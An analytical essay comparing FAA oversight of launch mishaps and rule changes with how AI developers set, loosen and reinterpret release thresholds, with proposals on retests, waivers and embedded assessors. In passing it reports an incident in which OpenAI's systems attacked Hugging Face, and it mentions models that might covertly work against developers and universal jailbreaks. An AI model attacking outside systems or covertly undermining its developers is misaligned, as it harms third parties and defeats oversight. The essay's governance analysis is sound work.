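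The FAA closed the case on 13 July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). The upper stage had damaged the booster with heat and pushed it into an unexpected position when it fired its engines to separate. Wrong settings in the booster's engine alarm system also contributed. SpaceX identified four corrective actions and could launch again three days later. An upper-stage engine had also failed, but the FAA did not give that as a reason for the investigation. SpaceX modified the hardware without publicly explaining the failure.

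The main arguments for letting companies investigate their own mishaps are speed and expertise. Each company's rockets are so specialised that FAA officials thought they would need 10 to 20 times as long to investigate a mishap themselves. Companies also have reason to find the fault because customers and insurers will want to know that they have fixed it. Some assign the investigation to staff who did not work on the failed rocket.

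NTSB officials raised the obvious objection, a conflict of interest, with GAO. FAA officials replied that they had never seen a company deliberately hide a violation. That is only mildly reassuring, because they would not have seen a well-hidden violation.

There is better evidence that companies stop investigating failures too soon. GAO read 40 investigation reports from before 2021, when the FAA began requiring companies to look for the root cause (the fundamental reason for a failure). Some reports identified only the technical fault. One gave a structural failure as the cause without explaining why the structure had failed. The FAA has also paid the independent Aerospace Corporation to review some investigations. In one case, the launch company had found two likely direct causes, while Aerospace found problems with several of the company's basic development processes.

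NASA reached broader conclusions than the companies in both of the FAA-licensed mishaps it investigated independently. In one, the company blamed a flaw in a tank's material, while NASA pointed to the company's basic processes. FAA officials argued that broader findings from Aerospace don't prove the companies' investigations were too narrow, because the FAA had asked Aerospace for wider observations. Their objection is fair, and GAO had only a handful of cases to compare. But the investigations of Starliner's early thruster failures were too narrow in the same way. Companies are well placed to find a faulty part, but they have less reason to conclude that their management was at fault for letting it fly.

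More outside reviews would reduce this problem while keeping the company's expertise. The FAA told GAO that it had "largely defaulted" to asking for Aerospace's help after mishaps. GAO also wanted the FAA to specify when a company may lead its own investigation. The agency had not done so by September 2025, though it had completed a separate evaluation of the whole process (GAO).

Outsiders have trouble checking the results. For *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*, Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a heavily redacted copy of SpaceX's report on the explosion of Starship's seventh test flight in 2025. SpaceX had used videos from cruise ships and a Caribbean resort to help count and track the debris. The FAA would not release information showing where the debris fell, although people on the ground had helped to supply it.

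### Flying again before the investigation ends

Since 2020, a company has been able to resume launches while it is still investigating a mishap. To do so, it applies for a return-to-flight determination, which GAO calls a "public safety determination". The company lists the systems critical to public safety, and the FAA checks whether any of them caused the mishap. The FAA also considers how serious the mishap was, whether the existing safety analysis still holds, and how well the company's safety organisation performed.

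The FAA made its first such determination after a battery failure cut a rocket's thrust and kept it from reaching orbit. By March 2023 the agency had made four and was encouraging companies to apply.

This follows from what the FAA licenses. If a bad battery can only make a rocket fall into an empty stretch of sea, the company and its customers bear the risk of another failure. But nobody can be sure a fault is harmless to the public until they know what it is. When the FAA argued in 2019 for requiring companies to find root causes, it warned that a fault that had hurt nobody could endanger the public on a later launch in different conditions.

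Starship shows how hard this judgement can be. Three of its five launches in 2025 ended in unexpected explosions, and two of them dropped burning debris across busy air routes, ProPublica reported. No aircraft was hit, but pilots had to change course. After the eighth flight, in March, the FAA told SpaceX it could not launch again until the agency closed the investigation or made a return-to-flight determination, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *FAA Approves Starship License Modifications*. In the same announcement, the FAA allowed SpaceX to increase launches from Texas from 5 a year to 25.

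The ninth flight also ended in a mishap. ProPublica found that neither the FAA nor the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had tried to suspend or revoke the licence, which the law allows when public safety requires it. Failure alone was no reason to revoke a licence, because the agency could reasonably expect test flights to fail. But debris had disrupted air traffic twice, so the FAA needed stronger evidence before another flight than if the rocket had fallen into empty sea.

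Waiting longer doesn't guarantee success either. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket had been grounded for about nine months when the company announced that it would fly again in November 2026 (Spaceflight Now, *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket*, 2026). It failed on 15 November because its first-stage engines did not get enough fuel (Wall, *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, 2026). Investigators were still looking for the root cause. This was the company's first lost mission (Aviation Week, *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*).

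Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket had exploded on its Florida pad during an engine test in May. Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) reported that the company had found a problem with an oxygen valve on one of the rocket's BE-4 engines, a type Vulcan also uses. Nothing so far links the two failures, but companies that share hardware need to share what they learn from accidents. In 2023 GAO found that the industry had no formal system for doing so.

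### Rewriting Part 450

The FAA wrote Part 450 to make licensing simpler and more flexible, according to its *Streamlined Launch and Reentry License Requirements*. In August 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14335 directed the transportation secretary to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" the rules where the law allowed, to simplify licensing further.

The FAA proposed five changes in October 2026. Most concern paperwork, such as electronic applications and a single submission for three safety analyses. The most important would give operators more freedom to show that an alternative method is as safe as the required one, according to DOT's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*. Its effect on safety will depend on how much evidence the FAA requires.

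The FAA made three more proposals on 9 November, with comments open until 9 December. *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (Jspace News, 2026) describes them in detail.

The first is for vehicles that fall out of orbit without anyone controlling where they land. An operator could skip one casualty calculation by showing that the vehicle will break into pieces too small and scattered to injure several people at once. The overall public risk limit would still apply. The FAA expects this to save about 60 hours of engineering work per application. The change looks sound because the agency has a physical reason to think the calculation adds little.

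The second change would let an operator switch off its ability to abort a flight during one phase and switch it back on later. At present, the operator can switch it off only when an abort would do little to reduce the risk over the whole of the remaining flight. The new rule would apply that test to each phase separately. This also makes sense in principle, but it adds a step that can fail, since the abort system has to work when the operator switches it back on.

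The third concerns a rocket that goes off course. Part 450 limits the average number of casualties to 0.01 for each type of failure, whether the operator aborts the flight or the rocket strays. Some companies calculated a separate figure for each outcome, and others counted only one. The FAA wants a single average covering both.

Suppose that after a certain failure the operator aborts nine times out of ten, causing an average of 0.002 casualties, and that the rocket strays the tenth time, causing 0.05. On its own, the second figure is five times the limit. If the FAA weights the average by likelihood, the combined figure is 0.0068, which is within the limit. The proposal would therefore be looser than separate limits for each outcome, though stricter than counting only the aborts. The FAA presents it as a clarification, but it would relax the limit for companies that had used the strictest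 reading.

In July 2026 the FAA also proposed making environmental reviews easier for launch companies (Pawlyk, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*, 2026). Earlier, for Starship, the agency let SpaceX prepare an environmental assessment, then reviewed it and approved the licence. Opponents sued in May 2023, arguing that the FAA should have carried out a fuller study, but a federal judge dismissed the case (The Texas Tribune, *Judge dismisses environmental lawsuit against FAA over failed SpaceX launch*, 2025).

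The Department of Transportation plans a larger overhaul of the licensing rules in 2027 and is hiring more staff for the FAA's space office, according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. A committee advising the FAA on Part 450 has recommended reviewing the risk limits themselves (Aerospace Rulemaking Committee). So far the proposals mostly change how companies show that they meet those limits. Raising the limit of 1 expected casualty per 10,000 launches would instead require people who gain nothing from a launch to accept more risk from it.

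## Release criteria at AI companies and how they have changed

SpaceX had to ask the FAA before exceeding a public risk limit, but AI companies mostly write their own limits, judge whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite them if they become hard to meet. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023 and logs the changes, so its decisions are easier to trace than most companies'. Its biggest change came in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

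### An if-then promise

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer promises to have certain safeguards working before it releases any model that reaches a dangerous capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold resembles a redline, and having the safeguards working is the release criterion.

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs (Anthropic, 2026). ASL-3 is mainly for models that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. It requires classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. It also requires security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic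 left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about such models.

Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is much harder to measure than hydrogen in a fuel connection. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available.

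### Nine versions

In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The table lists the main later changes, taken from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and classifies them by the four ways past a limit.

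| Version | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Up to six months between full evaluations, instead of three | New limit, looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | New limit, stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard | New limit, looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the commitment to pause with plans, reports and narrower commitments | New limit, looser |
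| 3.1, April 2026 | Specified what "double the rate of progress" means | Reinterpretation, put in writing |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let an outside trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter oversight, same limits |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | New limit |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out one way of crossing the threshold for automated AI research | New limit, looser |

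When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. It disclosed the lapse and doubled the interval between evaluations, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests (Anthropic, 2026). The policy also required a sixfold safety buffer, which the tests in one area had not been designed to establish. Anthropic dropped that requirement, saying that nobody could yet predict capabilities that precisely. Both reasons are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a rule it had just failed to meet, and it had not granted a waiver beforehand.

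Version 2.0 was stricter in another way, because it required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold instead of relying on tests fixed in advance. Missing evidence would therefore count against the model, as in the "Prove It's Safe" approach that the weather team for Atlas-Centaur 67 should have taken.

### A footnote changed days before a release

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 security standard. The old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the company had to guard against. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

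Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without working safeguards. It said they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also said that only a few employees might be capable of stealing the weights. Theft was mostly irrelevant to a second threat, a model sabotaging the company's own research.

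The argument about biological weapons is incomplete, because a single insider who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. Theft could be less likely than a jailbreak and still be worth guarding against, particularly since a company cannot recall stolen weights the way it can patch a jailbreak.

This was a new limit rather than a waiver, because it was public, came with a rationale and applied to later models too. But the timing still matters. NASA approved its waiver for the booster joints a week before STS-6 flew, which was a reason to suspect that the two were related. Anthropic described its amendment as minor and did not say whether it could have met the old standard by the release date. If it couldn't, the new footnote had the same effect as a waiver.

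The ASL-3 safeguards were a real fix. Anthropic built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own rule, and it credits the policy with making it do so. It also turned the safeguards on without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold.

### Dropping the pause

Up to version 2.2, Anthropic summed up its policy as a promise, which *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) states as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

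Anthropic said that some of its early expectations had turned out wrong. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the test results were too ambiguous, and American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that one company alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the higher levels, and cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help.

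The central argument was that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's purpose.

There is a serious case for changing a release rule that a company expects to break. NASA kept a rule against debris from the Shuttle's external tank even though every mission broke it, and managers learned to work around it. A company does better to admit such a problem early than to find an excuse on release day.

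But Anthropic's reasons concern the drawbacks of the old limit and the behaviour of its rivals, and they don't show that the models are less dangerous than it had assumed. When NASA raised the hydrogen limit for its Moon rocket, by contrast, it had test data on when the gas would burn. Anthropic's argument is closer to Michael Griffin's for flying STS-121 with the old foam ramps, which was partly that waiting had its own dangers. Any AI company can use the same argument against pausing, and if they all use it, none will pause. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, with one company pausing while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

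Anthropic's models were also getting close to the old limits. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

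### What replaced it

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and added a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company grades its progress in public. One goal was to build an internal system that found at least as many ways around Anthropic's biological and chemical safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

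Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models' dangers and safeguards and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must also approve the decision.

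Anthropic must arrange an external review if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information needed to judge the risk. It must also arrange one, public or private, whenever the trust requests it. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive after the company has decided. In this respect, they are more like mishap investigators than members of a flight readiness review.

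A narrower commitment to delay remains in an appendix. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This condition may seldom apply, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic also promises to match its competitors if all of them can make strong safety arguments, and to delay until it does.

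Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves release decisions, proposes changes to the policy and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". Lawrence Mulloy had similar powers over the Shuttle's boosters in 1985, when he imposed a launch constraint, decided what it meant and lifted it six times. The officer faces more checks than Mulloy did. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the unredacted risk reports. The board must approve changes to the policy, but not interpretations of it.

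### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic published its first one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group can therefore raise an objection with leadership but cannot stop a release, which gives it about as much power as the two officials who voted against launching STS-121.

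OpenAI also decided in advance when it could reduce its requirements in response to competition. It may do so if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

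This is effectively a waiver with conditions written in advance, like the Shuttle rule for clearing a cold-weather violation. It is better than an exception improvised under pressure, and it leaves the normal requirement in place. But the conditions are much less precise than a heat balance, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Staying ahead of the rival is also a weak standard if the rival is careless. If OpenAI's safeguards would stop 99 percent of misuse attempts and a competitor's would stop 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 60 percent and still meet that condition. Only its own estimate of the overall risk would prevent it from going so low.

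Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In 2025 the company added one for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also warned that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers adopted similar ones. All three companies have thus made some allowance for what their competitors do.

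### Biological weapons: a threshold without a number

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which it calls CB-2. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists. Two weeks later the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model.

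In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold but called this a much less clear decision than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the precautions. Fable, the version for general use, had a filter that passed requests on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. Anthropic tuned the filter to be cautious, and it affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Mythos had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of users.

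Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the next version in September, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). This was less cautious than its approach to ASL-3 in 2025, when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold and acted as if it had. The safeguards did at least limit the harm if its judgement was wrong.

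Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2, released in November, on difficult scientific projects. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

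The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have counted as crossing it. He is right that this is a serious gap. By contrast, an engineer could look up the Shuttle's minimum purge pressure and how NASA had derived it. If a company sees the results before it sets the threshold, each modest increase can seem too small to matter.

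### Automated research: 1.97 against a limit of 2

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a number. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.

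Anthropic clarified this threshold twice in 2026. In April it specified that the doubling applied to AI capabilities, not researcher productivity. In July it excluded cases where progress is only steady. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI had doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been.

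Its reason is that the threshold should detect progress that keeps speeding up as AI improves itself, and a steady rate might continue without speeding up. That is reasonable, but both clarifications came as the models were approaching the threshold, and each ruled out a reading that would have been easier to meet.

The July change took effect on the 8th. Anthropic's next risk report assessed models as of the 15th, and the public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic thought it "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

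No estimate of this kind is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

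Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and wrote in the model's system card that it had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company.

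They are compatible, but the policy's test of doubled progress applies to the pace of AI as a whole and covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed. Whether one model has met the test is a narrower question. In the system card, Anthropic therefore left the threshold unchanged but reinterpreted it, which allowed the company to treat the new model as below the threshold. Mowshowitz objected to that judgement, citing METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, had already argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

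Under version 2.2, crossing a threshold required specified safeguards to be in place before release. Under version 3.4, crossing a threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for security threats, but does not automatically stop a release. The company was still "evaluating the implications" when it filed.

Outsiders cannot easily check the determination. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. However, METR's broader study of AI research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material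 could speed up other developers. This may be true, but the redactions mean that the public must rely on METR's summary.

### A pause without a rule

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

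Anthropic combined a fix with a stricter limit that it chose for itself. This is good evidence that Anthropic could still pause after dropping the old commitment, as version 3.1 had pointed out. It also weakens the argument that competition prevents a company from waiting, at least for six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement.

Many critics remain unconvinced. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 people had protested against self-improving AI outside Anthropic's headquarters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway.

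That question is hard for outsiders to answer because the quoted announcement gives no measurable test for the higher standard. A Shuttle hold ended when a reading came back within limits or someone signed a waiver, whereas Anthropic will judge for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to begin training.

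## Keeping exceptions from wearing down AI release criteria

A measurable test would make a pause like Anthropic's easier for outsiders to judge, but a company under pressure can still evade the test by retesting until it passes or by reinterpreting the result. AI developers' frameworks contain much more about thresholds than about exceptions, so most of the ideas for controlling exceptions come from spaceflight.

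### A result just over the limit

Suppose a company will release a model only if at most 2 percent of misuse attempts get past its safeguards. A week before the release is due, testers find that 14 of 500 attempts, or 2.8 percent, succeed.

The company has the same options as a Shuttle team with a low purge pressure. It can improve the safeguards, raise the limit to 3 percent or sign a waiver for this model. It can also reinterpret the result. If reviewers decide that four of the 14 answers were harmless, the count falls to 10, which is exactly 2 percent.

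The company can also run the test again without changing the model. If the true rate is 2.8 percent, a fresh test of 500 attempts will pass, with 10 or fewer successes, about 17 percent of the time. The chance that five such tests all fail is 0.83⁵, or about 39 percent, so at least one passes about 60 percent of the time. A company that reported only the passing test would be publishing a real result for a model that had not improved.

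Banning retests would be unfair, though, because the first result could be bad luck. A model with a true rate of 1.5 percent would fail a single test of 500 about 14 percent of the time. Even at exactly 2 percent, testers would see 14 or more successes about 13 percent of the time.

The company therefore needs to decide before the first test how many retests it will allow, how large they will be and how it will count the earlier results. It could add the results together. The 14 successes from the first test would still count, so a second test of 500 could have no more than 6, and a model with a true rate of 2.8 percent would pass about 1 percent of the time. Or the company could allow a single retest of 2,000 attempts and judge the model on that alone. The 2.8 percent model would then pass about 1.5 percent of the time and the 1.5 percent model about 97 percent of the time. This takes four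 times as much testing, but it gives a good model a much better chance of passing.

A retest after a repair is different, because the old results no longer describe the product. The company can start a new count, but it needs attempts its engineers haven't seen, since they could otherwise pass by blocking just the 14 that worked. If the company thinks the first test was faulty, someone who doesn't know the second result should decide whether to discard the first. Reviewers who regrade the 14 successful attempts should also regrade the 486 failed ones, since the original graders may have missed some harmful answers. The company should publish every result, including the ones it discards.

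A stricter rule would make the company show that the true rate is below 2 percent, much as the lightning rules now require clear evidence that the weather is safe. For 95 percent confidence, the rule could allow only 4 successes in 500 attempts. But a model with a true rate of 1 percent, half the limit, would then fail more than half the time. All these figures assume that attempts succeed or fail independently, and that assumption would be badly wrong if one jailbreak worked on everything.

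### Reasons on record, and no changes for a model already tested

NASA's Shuttle rulebook recorded where each redline came from. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly commits the company to documenting why it considers an individual model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

The company should also record why it chose the limit. Suppose the company in the example chose 2 percent because its monitors usually ban an account after 20 suspicious requests. At 2 percent, an attacker has a 33 percent chance of at least one success before the ban, and at 3 percent the chance rises to 46 percent. With this reasoning on record, anyone who wants to raise the limit to 3 percent has to explain why a 46 percent chance is acceptable, or show that the monitors now ban accounts after fewer requests.

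Keeping such records takes time, and publishing them in full would let attackers learn how many tries they get. A more serious objection is that a written reason can be wrong or selective, like the rationale for the Shuttle's booster joints. But later reviewers could see what that rationale left out only because someone had written it down.

The company could also bar changes while a release is pending, much as NASA bars some waivers once a terminal count has started. The company would need to start the ban much earlier, because the pressure builds over weeks.

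A company that releases a new model every couple of months always has a release pending, so it would be better to tie the ban to the model. A looser limit would never apply to a model already being tested, but a stricter one could apply at once. The company in the example could still adopt a 3 percent limit, but not for the model due next week. Under this rule, Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025, eight days before a release, would have applied only to later models. The drawback is that a bad limit may sometimes delay a good model.

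### Waivers that run out

An AI company could name in advance who may waive each limit, as the National Research Council urged NASA to do, and give every waiver an expiry date.

A waiver for the 2.8 percent model might last 90 days. If the company hadn't met the limit by then, it would have to restrict the model or withdraw it. A second waiver of the same limit would need the chief executive's signature, and a third would need the board's. Someone outside the release team would count the waivers. Under this rule, Lawrence Mulloy's superiors at NASA would have heard about the O-ring launch constraint when he issued the second of his six waivers.

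An expiry date on a waiver is less useful when the company has published the model's weights, since it can't take them back. If the model is hosted, customers may depend on it by the time the waiver expires, and the company will be tempted to renew the waiver.

A bigger problem is that strict waiver rules make reinterpretation more attractive. If a waiver needs a senior signature but reinterpreting the limit doesn't, managers will prefer to reinterpret it. The count of exceptions therefore has to include interpretations. A count of formal changes alone would have missed Anthropic's reading of its automated research threshold in November 2026.

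### Who decides, and who can object

An AI company could leave waivers to someone whose pay and targets don't depend on release dates, like the independent authority that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA. OpenAI's process is less independent, because its leadership decides on releases. Executives can also propose changes to its governance framework. The company presents material changes to a board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than needing the committee's approval.

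The best objection is that someone who loses nothing from a delay may refuse too often. Delay can also do harm, for example if a new model has better safeguards than the one in use. One compromise is to let the chief executive overrule the safety official, but only in writing and with published reasons. Michael Griffin did roughly this before STS-121. This rule wouldn't stop a determined chief executive, but it would make clear who had accepted the risk.

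Recording dissent takes less effort. An AI company could ask each reviewer for a written view before the meeting, when nobody yet knows what the majority thinks, to catch the quiet disagreement that NASA's process can miss. Brinsa gives an example of what this can add. In METR's study of Anthropic, most of the METR staff involved judged that the company was likely improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Readers learn from "most" that the judgment was not unanimous, which a single verdict would not show.

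The drawback is legal. If a model later causes harm, the victims' lawyers will ask for every written objection, and reviewers who know this may write blandly or not at all. A company can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by asking reviewers for a probability and a sentence of explanation.

The FAA publishes its waivers, and a public register for AI releases would let outsiders count exceptions there too. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in the previous six months, but these are closer to in-flight anomalies than to waivers. Each entry in a register of waivers would list the limit, the test result, the person who signed and the expiry date. Some entries might show attackers where safeguards were weak, so the company would have to delay publishing them until engineers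 had fixed the problem. If the register were voluntary, it would contain only the exceptions that the company chose to call waivers.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice now both cover changes to a framework. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet both the EU code and California's SB 53. The company promises to publish any material change, and its justification, within 30 days. It also reviews the whole framework at least every 12 months. If it finds it has not followed the framework, it will draw up and carry out a remediation plan for the purposes of the EU code. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its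 own framework.

The code also requires OpenAI to reassess a model's risks, and update its report on the model as appropriate, if it has good grounds to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether an update is needed. A similar duty could have kept the rationale for NASA's 1983 O-ring waiver up to date. But OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, even though people may keep using the old one.

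These rules make changes visible but do little to prevent them. The company in the example could raise its limit to 3 percent on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change four weeks later. It would also have a legal reason to do so, because breaking a published limit can lead to a penalty, while changing the limit first requires only an explanation. SpaceX, by contrast, needs the FAA's approval before it changes the procedures in its launch licence. California and the EU could close much of this gap by requiring companies to publish a looser limit, say, 30 days before they use it.

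### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who see only the published report can't tell whether a company ran one test or five. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argues for placing assessors inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before release, so testing the finished model could not have caught it.

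Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

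OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors and narrower terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

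*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions for the AI evaluator Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

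In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz was right to welcome the programme and to think it fell short of Altman's promise. Engineers' worries about the Challenger O-rings were in memos and conversations that never reached the formal reviews, and an assessor with a list of approved contacts could easily miss something similar.

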